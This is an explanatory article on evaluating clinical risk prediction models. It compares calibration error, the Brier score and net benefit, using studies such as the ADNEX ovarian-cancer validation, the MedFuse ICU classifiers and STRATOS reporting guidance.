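In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction in Multimodal Clinical Condition Classification*, Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) tested models that predict 25 conditions in intensive-care patients from hospital records, chest X-rays or both. For conduction disorders, which affect the heart's electrical system, the records-only model had a calibration error of 1.1 percentage points, while MedFuse, which combines records and X-rays, had an error of 2.3 points. But MedFuse had the better Brier score, 0.064 compared with 0.100 for the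 records-only model. Predicting the prevalence for every patient would have scored about 0.102.

The records-only model was better calibrated but almost useless. Recalibration could not close the performance gap, because the model's average calibration error was already only 0.0145 with equal-sized bins. Its reliability term should be even smaller, because squaring an error below 1 makes it smaller. Its grouping loss, measured against the information in both the records and the X-rays, must have been at least about 0.02, and the remedy was to add the X-rays.

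### Choosing a model by calibration error

The label-frequency baseline in the triage study had a calibration error of only 0.009, although its predictions used no information about the patient. Manokhin (2026) found the same pattern in *The Manokhin Probability Matrix*, which ranked 21 classifiers by calibration and by c-statistic on 30 prediction tasks, only some of them medical. A forecast that gave everyone the prevalence ranked first on calibration and last on c-statistic. The calibration test favours such a forecast because it mainly checks whether the average prediction is right.

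In that comparison, recalibration improved the Brier score of XGBoost, a poorly calibrated model made of many decision trees, by 5.0% on average. Recalibrating CatBoost, a similar model that was already fairly well calibrated, improved its result on the calibration test but made its Brier score 2.2% worse.

The loss was far larger in Resin's study of image classifiers, also non-medical, where recalibration with bins more than doubled the Brier score. Gupta and Ramdas had recommended this method in 2022, after comparing methods by calibration error alone. The table also includes results for images with 100 classes and for a smoothed version of isotonic regression. Its figures are averages over seven classifiers, and all except accuracy are multiplied by 100.

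| Images | Recalibration | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 classes | None | 0.063 | 8.282 | 0.781 | 95.1% |
| 10 classes | Bins | 0.009 | 7.177 | 1.832 | 89.0% |
| 10 classes | Smoothed isotonic | 0.047 | 8.283 | 0.764 | 95.0% |
| 100 classes | None | 0.039 | 0.702 | 0.327 | 77.5% |
| 100 classes | Bins | 0.003 | 0.128 | 0.865 | 48.3% |
| 100 classes | Smoothed isotonic | 0.033 | 0.703 | 0.320 | 77.3% |

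With ten classes, binning improved reliability by 0.054 but reduced resolution by 1.105, about twenty times as much. With 100 classes, the Brier score after binning was 0.865, not far below the 0.99 of a forecast that ignores the image. Isotonic regression, smoothed so that different predictions stay different, improved reliability less than binning did but had the best overall scores.

Binning improved calibration when each class was checked separately, as in the table. When Resin instead estimated miscalibration for the whole set of probabilities for an image, binning raised it from 0.059 to 0.604 on the ten-class images. The binned probabilities for one image no longer had to add up to 100%. A medical model that reports a single risk can't have that problem, but it can still lose resolution.

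Good calibration does not guarantee usefulness in medical image models either. *MVC-Bench* (Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models, which classify an image by matching it to short written descriptions. The researchers adapted the models to each task by tuning the descriptions with a few labelled images, using several methods. The table gives results for three of these methods on retinal photographs (the APTOS dataset) and chest X-rays (RSNA18). The calibration errors are in percentage points and, as in the triage study, concern only the model's top class.

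| Tuning method | Retina: error | Retina: accuracy | X-ray: error | X-ray: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptSRC | 15.99 | 84.4% | 1.11 | 40.8% |
| KgCoOp | 3.85 | 76.3% | 10.07 | 43.9% |
| HiCroPL | 5.12 | 86.8% | 3.25 | 40.4% |

PromptSRC's calibration error on the X-rays was close to zero because its average confidence and its accuracy were both about 41%. A doctor could believe those probabilities, but the model's top class would still be wrong for most patients. On the retina photographs, KgCoOp had the lowest calibration error but was right less often than either of the others.

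Developers may not have to sacrifice accuracy for calibration. HiCroPL had the highest accuracy on the retina photographs and a fairly low calibration error. Across all their experiments, Sharifdeen and colleagues found that higher accuracy went with lower calibration error for some methods and with higher error for others.

### Errors that cancel between subgroups

Among patients with the same predicted risk, an overestimate in one subgroup can cancel an underestimate in another. Suppose a model predicts a 20% risk for equal numbers of men and women, but the true risk is 30% for the men and 10% for the women. The overall frequency is 20%, so the reliability term is 0. The term is 0.01 for each sex when calculated separately.

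In general, for patients with the same prediction,

average of the subgroup terms = overall term + variance of the frequencies between subgroups.

The average of the subgroup reliability terms is therefore never lower than the overall reliability term. If the model had access to the patients' sex, the extra variance is also part of its grouping loss. Recalibrating all patients together would leave every prediction at 20%, but recalibrating men and women separately would correct the predictions for both groups.

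A small subgroup can have a large error with little effect on the reliability term. Suppose 5% of the patients given a 20% risk belong to a group whose true risk is 35%, and the prediction is correct for the rest. The overall frequency is then 20.75%, and the reliability term is 0.0075² = 0.00006. For the small group alone, the term is 0.0225, about 400 times as large. If the other patients' true risk were 19.2% instead of 20%, the term for all the patients together would be practically zero.

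The obvious remedy is to check calibration in subgroups separately, but small samples inflate the estimated calibration error. Evaluators also have to choose which subgroups to check, because checking every combination of patient characteristics would mean testing strong calibration.

Cancellation also depends on the mix of patients. If men made up 80% of the patients given a 20% risk at a hospital, and the true risks of men and women were the same as before, the event would happen to 26% of the group and the reliability term would be 0.0036 instead of 0.

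Several things change at once when a model moves to new patients. Sharifdeen and colleagues tuned models on one set of retina photographs, Messidor, and tested them on others taken with different cameras in different clinics. HiCroPL and KgCoOp both had calibration errors of just under 5 percentage points on Messidor. When tuned only on Messidor, they had errors of 24 and 54 points on the APTOS photographs. They also ranked calibration methods on the original images and again on new ones, for retina photographs, tissue slides and X-rays. Across 30 such comparisons, the two rankings were on average unrelated. These tests can't show how much of the change came from a different mix of patients.

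### Scores split by outcome

Subgroups for a calibration check must be defined by something known before the outcome, such as age or predicted risk. Splitting patients by whether they had the event does not test calibration. Suppose 10% of patients have an event and a model correctly gives everyone a 10% risk. The Brier score is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81 among patients with the event and 0.1² = 0.01 among the rest. The first score is high even though the model is calibrated, because the best possible prediction for a group selected for having the event is 100%, and any lower prediction counts as error.

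Lechuga López and colleagues calculated both the Brier score and calibration error separately for patients who had a condition and those who did not. Across the 25 conditions, MedFuse's calibration error averaged 2.1 percentage points overall, 49.2 for patients with the condition and 8.9 for those without it. The researchers conclude that the overall figure hides severe miscalibration and that the models are systematically overconfident. Their formula groups patients by predicted class, which would be a fair test, but in their calculation they grouped patients by recorded outcome.

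Gastrointestinal haemorrhage is a good test of this conclusion. In the training data, 7.08% of patients had it. The table compares the records-only model with a forecast of 7.08% for everyone, assuming the same prevalence among the test patients. Brier scores are multiplied by 100, and calibration errors are in percentage points.

| | All patients | With the condition | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
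| Brier score, records-only model | 6.52 | 84.09 | 0.58 |
| Brier score, 7.08% for everyone | 6.58 | 86.3 | 0.50 |
| Calibration error, records-only model | 0.58 | 91.64 | 6.89 |
| Calibration error, 7.08% for everyone | 0 | 92.92 | 7.08 |

The forecast of 7.08% is perfectly calibrated by construction, yet its error among patients with the condition is larger than the model's. The model's error of 91.64 points means that patients who had a haemorrhage had an average predicted risk of 8.4%. The average for the other patients was 6.9%, so the model barely separated the two groups. Its predictions contained little information about who would bleed, but these figures are not evidence that the predictions were badly calibrated.

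The difference in error between patients with and without the condition follows from the prevalence. If the average predicted risk is right, the total shortfall from 100% among patients with the condition equals the total predicted risk among the others. The average error is therefore (1 − π)/π times as large in patients with the condition, where π is the prevalence. At a prevalence of 7.1%, this ratio is 13.1, and the model's was 13.3. For acute kidney failure, with a prevalence of 32%, the expected ratio is 2.1, which matches the study's results with equal-sized bins. All 25 conditions affected fewer than half the patients, so even perfectly calibrated models would usually have shown larger average errors among patients with the condition.

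Reducing calibration error among patients who have a condition can make the probabilities much worse overall. The researchers retrained MedFuse with extra weight on patients who had each condition. Those patients' average calibration error fell from 49.2 to 8.4 points, but the overall Brier score rose from 0.135 to 0.197, which is worse than the 0.157 or so from giving every patient the prevalence as their risk. For haemorrhage, the retrained model's average predicted risk was about 40%, nearly six times the prevalence. The researchers acknowledge that the weighting shifts error from patients with the condition to those without it, but they still describe the result as a partial improvement in calibration.

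The study's results on deferral don't depend on this interpretation. The researchers tested whether a model performs better when it refers its most uncertain cases to a doctor, and often it did not. For acute cerebrovascular disease, which includes stroke, the records-only model had a c-statistic of 0.87 on all patients but averaged only 0.57 as it referred more and more of them. The researchers attribute this to miscalibration, because conditions with larger errors among affected patients also tended to have worse results under deferral. Prevalence could explain both the larger errors and the worse results. When a condition is rare, a well-calibrated model is most certain about patients at very low risk, so referring the uncertain cases removes most of the patients who have the condition and leaves few for the model to identify.

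## From scores to clinical decisions

An error in a predicted risk changes a decision only if it puts the patient on the wrong side of the threshold at which treatment becomes worthwhile. That threshold depends on how much harm a missed disease does compared with unnecessary treatment. The Brier score and cross-entropy don't take it into account, so researchers who want to know whether a model improves decisions need another measure.

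### How a threshold expresses relative harm

Let B be the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, and C the harm of treating one who does not. For a patient with risk p, treatment has an expected benefit of pB and an expected harm of (1 − p)C. The two are equal when

p = C/(B + C).

The decision threshold t satisfies t/(1 − t) = C/B, where C is the harm of treating someone unnecessarily and B is the harm of missing a case. Choosing a threshold therefore implies a ratio between the two harms. A threshold of 10% means that missing a case is 9 times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily. At 5% it is 19 times as bad, and at 40% it is 1.5 times as bad.

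The threshold should therefore come from a judgement about the treatment, not from the validation data. Some researchers instead choose the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease whom the model labels high risk) and specificity (the share of patients without it whom the model labels low risk). Van Calster and colleagues object that this treats the prevalence as the best threshold. For the ovarian tumour model ADNEX, the threshold would be 49% in the validation sample, which implies accepting about one unnecessary extensive operation for each cancer properly treated. Few surgeons would accept so many missed cancers to avoid unnecessary operations.

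Patients with the same predicted risk can have different treatment thresholds. Zhu, Zheng and Chan (2024), in *Weighted Brier Score*, give the example of aggressive cancer surgery, from which younger patients generally gain more. If the threshold is 10% for younger patients and 20% for older ones, a predicted risk of 15% is a reason to operate on a younger patient but not an older one.

### Net benefit

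Net benefit counts the patients whom a model correctly selects for treatment and subtracts those it selects unnecessarily, weighted by their relative harm:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t).

TP (true positives) is the number of patients at or above the threshold who have the disease, and FP (false positives) is the number at or above it who do not. A higher net benefit is better, and its maximum is the prevalence.

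At a threshold of 10%, ADNEX labelled 578 of the 894 women high risk, of whom 414 had cancer and 164 did not. Its net benefit was 414/894 − (164/894)/9 = 0.443. Treating nobody has a net benefit of 0, and performing the extensive operation on every woman has a net benefit of 434/894 − (460/894)/9 = 0.428. Most of the 0.443 could therefore have been achieved without a model.

The difference of 0.014 is still worth having. Compared with performing extensive surgery on every woman, ADNEX would have spared 296 women an unnecessary extensive operation and missed 20 cancers. If one missed cancer counts as much as nine unnecessary operations, sparing 296 women is worth as much as finding about 33 cancers, which leaves a gain equivalent to finding 13 cancers. Sparing 13 in every 100 women an unnecessary extensive operation, without missing any cancers, would give the same gain.

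Clinicians disagree about the threshold, so evaluators usually plot a decision curve, which shows net benefit over a range of thresholds next to the lines for treating everyone and treating nobody. ADNEX had a higher net benefit than both default strategies at every threshold from 5% to 40%, the range that clinicians had named.

Net benefit is proper but not strictly proper, because it depends only on which side of the threshold each predicted risk falls. In the simulation by Van Calster and colleagues, one distortion divided every true risk under 10% by ten and moved all the others most of the way to 100%. The distorted risks had an average calibration error of 47 percentage points and a Brier score of 0.442, compared with 0.177 for the true risks. Both sets had a net benefit of 0.231 at the 10% threshold, because no patient's risk had crossed it. Doctors could safely have used the distorted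 risks for that one decision, but not to tell patients how likely they were to have the disease.

### The objection to the Brier score

Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers argue in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* that the wrong test can get the better Brier score. In their hypothetical example, 20% of cancer surgery patients have cancer that has spread to nearby lymph nodes. Removing the nodes does relatively little harm, while leaving diseased ones behind leads to a recurrence, so the probability threshold for removing them should be low.

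Two tests are available. One has a specificity of 95% and a sensitivity of 50%, and the other has a specificity of 50% and a sensitivity of 95%. The table also includes the two default strategies and four versions of a prediction model with a c-statistic of about 0.75.

| Test, strategy or model | Brier score, results as 0% or 100% | Brier score, predicted risks | Net benefit at 5% | At 10% | At 20% |
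|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0.2000 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treat everyone | 0.8000 | – | 0.1579 | 0.1111 | 0 |
| Specific test | 0.1400 | 0.1169 | 0.0979 | 0.0956 | 0.0900 |
| Sensitive test | 0.4100 | 0.1386 | 0.1689 | 0.1456 | 0.0900 |
| Model, well calibrated | – | 0.1386 | 0.1595 | 0.1236 | 0.0716 |
| Model, risks too high | – | 0.1708 | 0.1583 | 0.1160 | 0.0423 |
| Model, risks too low | – | 0.1540 | 0.1483 | 0.0986 | 0.0413 |
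| Model, risks far too low | – | 0.1760 | 0.0921 | 0.0372 | 0.0076 |

Each test has two Brier scores because there are two ways to turn a positive or negative result into a probability. The first counts a positive result as a risk of 100% and a negative result as 0%, which makes the Brier score equal to the error rate. Among 1,000 patients, the specific test misses 100 cases and gives 40 false alarms, so it scores 0.14. The sensitive test misses only 10 but gives 400 false alarms, so it scores 0.41.

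The second way sets each patient's probability to the share of patients with the same test result who have the disease. For the specific test, this is 100 of the 140 patients who test positive (71%) and 100 of the 860 who test negative (12%). For the sensitive test, the shares are 32% after a positive result and 2% after a negative one. The specific test still has the better Brier score, 0.1169 compared with 0.1386. These probabilities are calibrated by construction, so the reliability term is 0 for both tests and the whole difference in score is in resolution. At a threshold of 10%, however, the sensitive test has the higher net benefit, 0.19 − 0.40/9 = 0.1456 compared with 0.10 − 0.04/9 = 0.0956.

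The specific test's net benefit of 0.0956 assumes that doctors treat only the patients who test positive. But patients who test negative have a risk of 12%, so a doctor with a threshold of 10% should treat them too. The test result would then not change who is treated, and the net benefit would be that of treating everyone, 0.1111. This is still lower than the sensitive test's net benefit, so the objection still holds.

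The same problem occurs when prediction models are miscalibrated. The second and third versions raise or lower every patient's log odds by 1. The version with risks that are too low has the better Brier score, but at a threshold of 10% its net benefit is lower than that of treating everyone. The version with risks that are too high has a slightly higher net benefit than treating everyone. The two measures can also disagree in the opposite direction. Assel and colleagues give an example with a prevalence of 70% and a very harmful treatment, where the more sensitive test has the better Brier score but the more specific test has the higher net benefit at a threshold of 80%.

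Their comparison with treating everyone is less convincing. That strategy gets a Brier score of 0.80 only because they count it as predicting a 100% risk for every patient. A doctor may treat everyone while believing that each patient's risk is 20%, and that forecast scores 0.16.

The mistake they warn about appears in published research. They cite a comparison of Zika tests in which a test with 29% sensitivity and 97% specificity had a much better Brier score than one with 81% sensitivity and 58% specificity. They also cite a study that chose fertility models by Brier score and then recommended them to help doctors choose drug doses.

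Assel and colleagues accept that the score measures the quality of predictions independently of any clinical situation, and they have used it themselves in the early stages of building models. Hoessly likewise treats the clinical consequences as a separate question, which researchers can address in a second step, for example with net benefit.

### The Brier score as an average over thresholds

There is also a mathematical reply, which explains why the Brier score preferred the specific test. Suppose the harms of a missed case and an unnecessary treatment add up to 1, so that at threshold t they are 1 − t and t. With FN as the number of missed cases, the average loss per patient is

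L(t) = t × FP/n + (1 − t) × FN/n.

Net benefit at threshold t is π − L(t)/(1 − t), where π is the prevalence and L(t) is the loss at that threshold. At any single threshold, the model with the lower loss therefore has the higher net benefit.

The Brier score is twice the average of L(t) over all thresholds from 0% to 100%. If a patient with predicted risk p has the disease, doctors with thresholds above p wrongly withhold treatment. Integrating the loss, 1 − t, over those thresholds gives (1 − p)²/2. If the patient does not have the disease, doctors with thresholds below p treat unnecessarily, and integrating the loss, t, gives p²/2. Doubling either result gives the patient's squared error.

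*Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) plots 2L(t) against the threshold t. This plot is called a Brier curve because the area under it is the Brier score. Cross-entropy is the area under the curve of L(t)/(t(1 − t)), so it depends much more than the Brier score on decisions at very low and very high thresholds.

For the two lymph node tests, a doctor who acts on the calibrated probabilities does better with the sensitive test at thresholds from about 2% to 20%, and with the specific test from 20% to 71%. Outside these ranges the tests are equal because neither would change the decision. The Brier score gives every threshold the same weight, so the specific test scores better because it is better over a wider range. The sensitive test is still the better choice for surgeons whose thresholds are all below 20%.

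### Scores for the relevant thresholds

One way to keep irrelevant thresholds from affecting the Brier score is to leave them out. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) propose a bounded Brier score that averages the loss only between a lower limit a and an upper limit b. The evaluator raises predicted risks below a to a, lowers those above b to b, calculates the Brier score, and subtracts the score that perfect predictions would get under the same limits. Dividing by 2(b − a) gives the average of L(t) between the limits. (Flores and colleagues leave out the 2, which doesn't affect the ranking of models.) Between 5% and 20%, the average loss is 0.059 for the sensitive test and 0.080 for the specific one, so the bounded score ranks them as the surgeons would.

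Flores and colleagues tried this on four models that predict breast cancer. Doctors can offer the drug tamoxifen to women at high risk, but published thresholds for high risk range from 1.66% to 3%. A version of XGBoost that the researchers had adapted to a 2% threshold had the worst overall Brier score (0.0415, against 0.0263 for each other model) and cross-entropy (0.193, against about 0.156). But it did best on the bounded versions of both scores, which cover only the range from 1.66% to 3%. The researchers give no confidence intervals for these differences. Even if the ranking is right, it supports using the model only for decisions about tamoxifen, because the poor overall scores suggest that its risk estimates are wrong outside that range.

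Zhu and colleagues keep all thresholds but give more weight to the relevant ones. If every threshold has some weight, the score remains strictly proper, and it still splits into calibration, discrimination and uncertainty. They describe the weights with beta distributions, a family of curves between 0 and 1. Two of their examples, Beta(2,8) and Beta(3,15), peak at a threshold of 12.5%, where a missed case is seven times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. The second is more concentrated around the peak.

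Flores and colleagues object that doctors would find it hard to choose or justify the spread of such a distribution. In the lymph node example, the spread changes which test has the better weighted score. The sensitive test scores better with Beta(3,15), but the specific test scores better with Beta(2,8), because 44% of the weight is then on thresholds above 20%, compared with 31% for Beta(3,15). A range with two limits is easier to discuss with clinicians, although it gives no weight to thresholds just outside it.

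Any average over thresholds also depends on an assumption about why the thresholds differ, because a threshold fixes only the ratio of the two harms. In the formula for net benefit, the harm of a missed case is always 1, and the harm of unnecessary treatment rises from 0.11 at a threshold of 10% to 1 at a threshold of 50%. In L(t), over the same range, the harm of a missed case falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and the harm of unnecessary treatment rises from 0.1 to 0.5. This difference in scale doesn't affect the choice of model at a single threshold, but it can change the result of an average.

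Millard and colleagues discuss biopsies for suspected prostate cancer. Older men might reasonably have a higher threshold for biopsy, because they lose fewer years of life if doctors miss a cancer and are more likely to suffer complications from the procedure. The harm of a missed cancer therefore falls as the harm of a biopsy rises, which fits the Brier curve better than net benefit, but the sum of the two harms may not stay the same. If one model is best at every relevant threshold, it doesn't matter how the harms vary, and a decision curve is enough to show that the model is best.

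Net benefit measures a model's value only for decisions to treat or not to treat on either side of a threshold, as Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues point out in *The continuous net benefit*. Some predictions inform a range of actions, such as how often to invite someone for a check-up. A single threshold describes these decisions poorly, and accuracy across the whole scale matters more for them.

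### The validation of ADNEX

In *Comparison of the ADNEX and ROMA risk prediction models* (2024), Landolfo, Ceusters and colleagues validated ADNEX on the 894 women, all of whom had surgery. The women came from five oncology centres and one non-oncology centre in four countries. The table gives the results that Van Calster and colleagues calculated for these women before and after recalibration, with cross-entropy divided by the number of women.

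| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| c-statistic (AUROC) | 0.911 | 0.911 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Calibration slope | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Integrated calibration index | 0.094 | 0.014 |
| Brier score | 0.133 | 0.118 |
| Cross-entropy (nats) | 0.414 | 0.377 |
| Net benefit at 10% | 0.443 | 0.444 |
| Sensitivity at 10% | 95.4% | 98.4% |
| Specificity at 10% | 64.3% | 41.5% |

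ADNEX ranked the women well but underestimated their risk. It predicted about 353 cancers, but 434 women had cancer. The calibration slope was close to 1, so the spread of the risks was about right, but most of them were too low. The average error was 9 percentage points. A woman with a predicted risk of 30% had an actual risk of about 50%, which could matter a great deal to her even if the surgeon would perform the same operation either way.

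Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated the model by fitting a logistic regression of the outcome on the log odds of the predicted risk. This raised the predicted risks without changing their order, so the c-statistic stayed the same. The Brier score and cross-entropy improved by about a tenth, but net benefit at the 10% threshold hardly changed.

Recalibration moved 118 more women above the threshold, most of them with original risks between about 4% and 10%. Thirteen of them had cancer and 105 did not. If missing one cancer does as much harm as nine unnecessary operations, 105 unnecessary operations do as much harm as missing 11.7 cancers, so finding 13 more was only just worth it. The cancer rate among these women was 11%, almost exactly at the threshold, so operating on them brought little gain or loss. Recalibration made the probabilities much more accurate and changed the recommendation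 for one woman in eight, but by this measure the decisions were about as good as before.

The results leave little doubt that Van Calster and colleagues fitted and tested the recalibration on the same women, though they do not say so outright. After recalibration, the observed-to-expected ratio and the slope are exactly 1.000 and the calibration intercept is exactly 0.000. Logistic regression always gives these values on the data used to fit it, but new patients would almost certainly have given slightly different ones.

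The improvement in the scores is probably still real. Fitting two numbers to 894 patients should make cross-entropy look only about 2/894, or 0.002 nats, better than it would on new patients of the same kind, and the observed improvement was 0.037 nats. This reasoning doesn't cover patients at other hospitals, whose predicted risks may not need the same correction.

Landolfo and colleagues also tested ROMA, another model for the same purpose. Its c-statistic was 0.85, which many researchers would call good, but it underestimated risk more than ADNEX did. It had no clinical utility at thresholds below 27%, so a surgeon who used the common threshold of 10% would have done at least as well without it.

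### Why calibration may not carry over

The ADNEX model is a recent example of a model that was not well calibrated for later patients at a different mix of hospitals, though it may have been well calibrated when its developers finished it.

A higher prevalence alone does not explain such a change. If a hospital sees more women with suspicious scans, ADNEX will predict a high risk for more of them, and the predictions can still match the observed frequencies. Calibration fails when patients with the same recorded information have a different risk than before. This can happen at a specialist centre, because other doctors may have referred women there for worrying signs that the model does not include. In the validation, the odds of cancer were on average about 2.25 times the predicted odds, so a woman with a predicted risk of 20% would have a true risk of about 36%.

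Van Calster and colleagues list differences in patients, measurement and treatment as reasons why performance varies between places and periods. Two hospitals may measure the same tumour differently on ultrasound and so get different predicted risks. For models that predict future events, better preventive treatment can lower the event rate and make previously correct risks too high. The ADNEX results don't show which cause was responsible, and the remedy depends on the cause. A one-off recalibration corrects a stable difference between hospitals but will go out of date if practice keeps changing.

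The same correction can do harm at another hospital. If the original ADNEX risks were right there, the recalibrated model would turn a correct 30% into about 50%. Checking calibration separately at each hospital can reveal this problem, and *Validation of models to diagnose ovarian cancer* made such checks at 17 centres. *Head-to-head comparison of the RMI and ADNEX models* combined 11 studies of 8,271 tumours and estimated the probability that a model would be useful in a new centre. That probability is more relevant to a hospital than an average over past studies, but most of the 11 studies had a high risk of bias.

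### What reporting guidance asks for

The most detailed recent advice comes from STRATOS, an international initiative that writes guidance on statistical methods. Van Calster and colleagues prepared it, and *The Lancet Digital Health* published it in December 2025 as *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025). After reviewing 32 measures, it recommends reporting four things:

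- the c-statistic
- a calibration plot
- a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit with a decision curve
- a plot of the predicted risks for patients with and without the event

The Brier score and cross-entropy are among the 17 measures that meet the guidance's two requirements, which are to be proper and not to mix statistical performance with clinical value. The preprint classes them as neither essential nor inadvisable, because separate assessments of discrimination and calibration are more informative about a single model. It describes the scores as more useful for comparing models. It gives the same rating to summaries of calibration error, including the squared kind that estimates the Brier reliability term, because they hide the direction and nature of the error.

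The preprint recommends confidence intervals where possible, except for measures of clinical utility, where experts disagree about whether intervals make sense. It also recommends restricting a decision curve to reasonable thresholds. Calibration is described as less important in studies that validate a model on the population it came from, because the main risk there is overfitting, which the calibration slope can reveal.

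TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a reporting checklist for prediction models that use regression or machine learning. It concerns how completely researchers describe their aims, methods, results and interpretation. Van Calster and colleagues recommend following it, and Millard and colleagues note that it refers to decision curves as a way to assess clinical utility.

*Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)* lists the Brier score with calibration plots as a measure of calibration, although the score also depends on discrimination. The paper also describes the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of high-risk patients who have the event, as particularly important when one outcome is much rarer than the other. By contrast, the STRATOS guidance advises against F1, the only one of its 32 measures that fails both requirements.

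Researchers outside medicine rarely report either score. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 machine-learning conferences, one of them on health. At the two general conferences, more than half of the papers on yes-or-no classifiers reported accuracy, while fewer than 15% used a proper score such as the Brier score or cross-entropy. At the health conference, the most common measure was the c-statistic, which would not have shown that ADNEX's risks were too low.
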